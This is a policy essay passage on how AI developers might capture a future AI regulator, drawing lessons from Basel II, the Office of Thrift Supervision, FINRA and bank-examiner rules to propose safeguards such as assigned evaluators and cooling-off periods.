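Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, a blog post, argues that rules like these will protect the companies that help write them. Under Hassabis's plan, industry would supply most of the money, and the leading developers would advise on the early tests. The body he proposes would build its own tests only "eventually". Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily. A large company can easily afford staff to manage such a review, but a small one may not be able to. A co-founder of the French developer Mistral made this argument against the EU AI Act when the company had about 20 employees.

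The companies can reply that the rules bind them most. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, such as those from startups and universities. Anthropic's June framework would also exempt companies that fall below both its revenue and research-spending limits.

The revenue exemption works well for startups, but less well for a company that has just outgrown it. Suppose compliance costs $30 million a year and the duties begin at $500 million in revenue. A developer with $400 million in revenue pays nothing, one with $600 million pays 5% of its revenue, and one with $50 billion pays 0.06%. The company with $600 million may be the most serious challenger to the largest firm. Lawmakers could phase in the paperwork as revenue grows, but they should not phase in protections such as secure storage of model weights, because a model stolen from a small company is just as dangerous as one stolen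 from a large company.

Tech Trenches also warns that small teams will cross the threshold as efficiency improves. That would happen if the threshold were a fixed level of capability, but not if it were a fixed amount of computing power, because efficiency gains make it easier to stay below that amount.

Developers that publish their models' weights have a separate complaint, because a review delays the free distribution on which their strategy depends. The delay would hurt even Meta, which is large enough to afford the review. Reviewing weights before release has a safety reason, since nobody can recall them once they are published, but a developer that keeps its weights private gains commercially from the delay, whatever its reasons for supporting the rule.

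Basel II favoured large banks by giving them lower capital requirements that small banks could not get. Most of the AI proposals of 2026 instead favour small developers by exempting them. A law that let developers replace a default tier of safeguards with their own approved assessment would favour large developers. Only the richest could afford the evidence needed for lighter safeguards, just as only the larger German banks could afford approved models. A regulator could narrow the gap by paying for shared tests that any developer may use.

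### Influence on the text of rules

Firms can influence what a rule requires, how officials measure compliance, and how an individual examiner applies it. Each needs a different safeguard.

Financial regulators usually publish a draft rule and invite comments. This puts the industry's arguments on record, but the debate has not been balanced. In a survey that Pagliari cites, trade unions, consumer groups, other non-governmental organisations and research institutions made up less than 10% of respondents to financial consultations. Consultation also failed small banks during the making of Basel II, because they received the detailed proposal after the Basel Committee had chosen its approach.

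Banks also lobby in coalitions with other businesses, which Pagliari and Young (2014) examine in *Leveraged interests*. A manufacturer that borrows from a bank may join it in opposing a rule that makes loans more expensive. AI developers' customers have a similar reason to oppose rules that delay new models, so support for developers from many industries would be weak evidence about safety.

An AI regulator should therefore consult before deciding whether to rely on self-assessments at all, and should pay some outside specialists to take part. It should also publish any draft text that a company gives to officials. Within two days of press reports about its bill, Anthropic agreed to reconsider parts of it.

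### Influence on how officials measure risk

A company that cannot weaken a rule may still be able to influence the test used to judge whether it complies. Fewer outsiders notice this influence, because the arguments are about sample sizes and scoring instead of public safety.

Finance tries to protect assessors by making their fees compulsory, so that a firm cannot stop paying after an unwelcome result. This works badly if the firm can choose whom to pay. The Office of Thrift Supervision, an American agency, was funded by fees from the savings banks it supervised, and lenders could choose it as their regulator. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, switched to it from another regulator in 2007. Washington Mutual, which supplied between 12% and 15% of the agency's income, collapsed in 2008 in the largest bank failure in American history. Congress abolished the agency two years later.

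FINRA's members cannot easily choose another regulator, but its record is mixed. Members paid it $958.8 million in regulatory fees in 2024. Andrew Tuch, a law professor quoted by Tech Trenches, read its disciplinary cases from 2008 to 2013 and found that it had sanctioned only 18 investment bankers, none for advising on a public merger or a registered share offering. There might have been few offences to sanction, but Tuch concluded that self-regulation had failed in this field. Public members must outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reports concern that public members can develop conflicts of interest over time.

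Anthropic's draft bill forbids payments tied to an evaluation's outcome, but a developer could still hire a more lenient evaluator the following year, much as a bond issuer could switch rating agencies before the financial crisis. It would be safer for the Commerce Department to assign evaluators and set their fees. The Council on Foreign Relations article goes further, proposing that AI companies be barred from funding the work of defining what "safe" and "tested" mean and pay for shared testing equipment instead.

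### Influence on individual examiners

Regular rotation is meant to stop examiners from identifying with the bank they supervise, but it may act too slowly. In 2009 the New York Fed asked Columbia University professor David Beim to review its supervision, and one interviewee told him that capture had set in within three weeks on the job. If examiners adopt a bank's outlook that quickly, moving them after five years does little good. Bringing in colleagues from other teams to challenge findings can work sooner.

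Regulators also limit examiners' freedom to take jobs at the firms they supervise. Senior American bank examiners must wait a year after leaving before taking paid work at a bank they examined. Pagliari finds only mixed evidence that the prospect of such jobs makes regulators lenient. Some research suggests that firms prefer to hire tougher regulators, perhaps because toughness demonstrates skill.

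A waiting period for regulators who leave for the industry does not cover those who join from it, and in Haselmann and colleagues' study, the regulators who followed large banks most closely had come from the industry. An AI regulator could hardly refuse to hire developers' former staff, because few other people have the skills. It could bar them from examining their old employer for several years and make them sell their shares in it. If the company is worth more than a trillion dollars, those shares could influence an examiner more than a future salary would.

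### What Basel II does and does not predict

Lall expects early access to matter most where no legislature properly examines the resulting rules. Congress would have to pass any of the American bills, so Anthropic's early start gives it less of an advantage than the IIF had. The greater risk comes later, when an agency or standards body decides how many hours of testing are enough and which evaluators qualify. Basel II suggests that the largest developers will attend those meetings and few others will.

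The banking precedent also suggests that a serious accident would weaken AI developers' influence only for a while. After Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, political leaders demanded stricter capital rules and the Basel Committee proposed them. According to Lall, the banks recovered their influence once economies began growing again in 2010, when the Committee set the minimum leverage ratio at only 3% and postponed making it binding.

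But Lall wrote before the leverage ratio and the extra requirement for the largest banks became binding. Commain (2022) points out that Basel III introduced several demanding measures that the industry had strongly opposed. In 2016 the IIF sent the Committee an 83-page letter opposing curbs on internal models (Treasury & Risk, 2016), but the Committee adopted curbs the next year. Regulators can therefore withdraw a concession to large firms, though in this case they did so only after 13 years and a financial crisis.

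Large banks all gained from lower capital requirements under Basel II, but AI developers that sell access to their models want different laws from those that give away the weights. Developers may therefore not lobby as a bloc, and Young's research suggests that such conflicts will weaken their influence. They are more likely to agree that regulators should accept developers' own test results, so a regulator should be especially careful with their advice on that subject.
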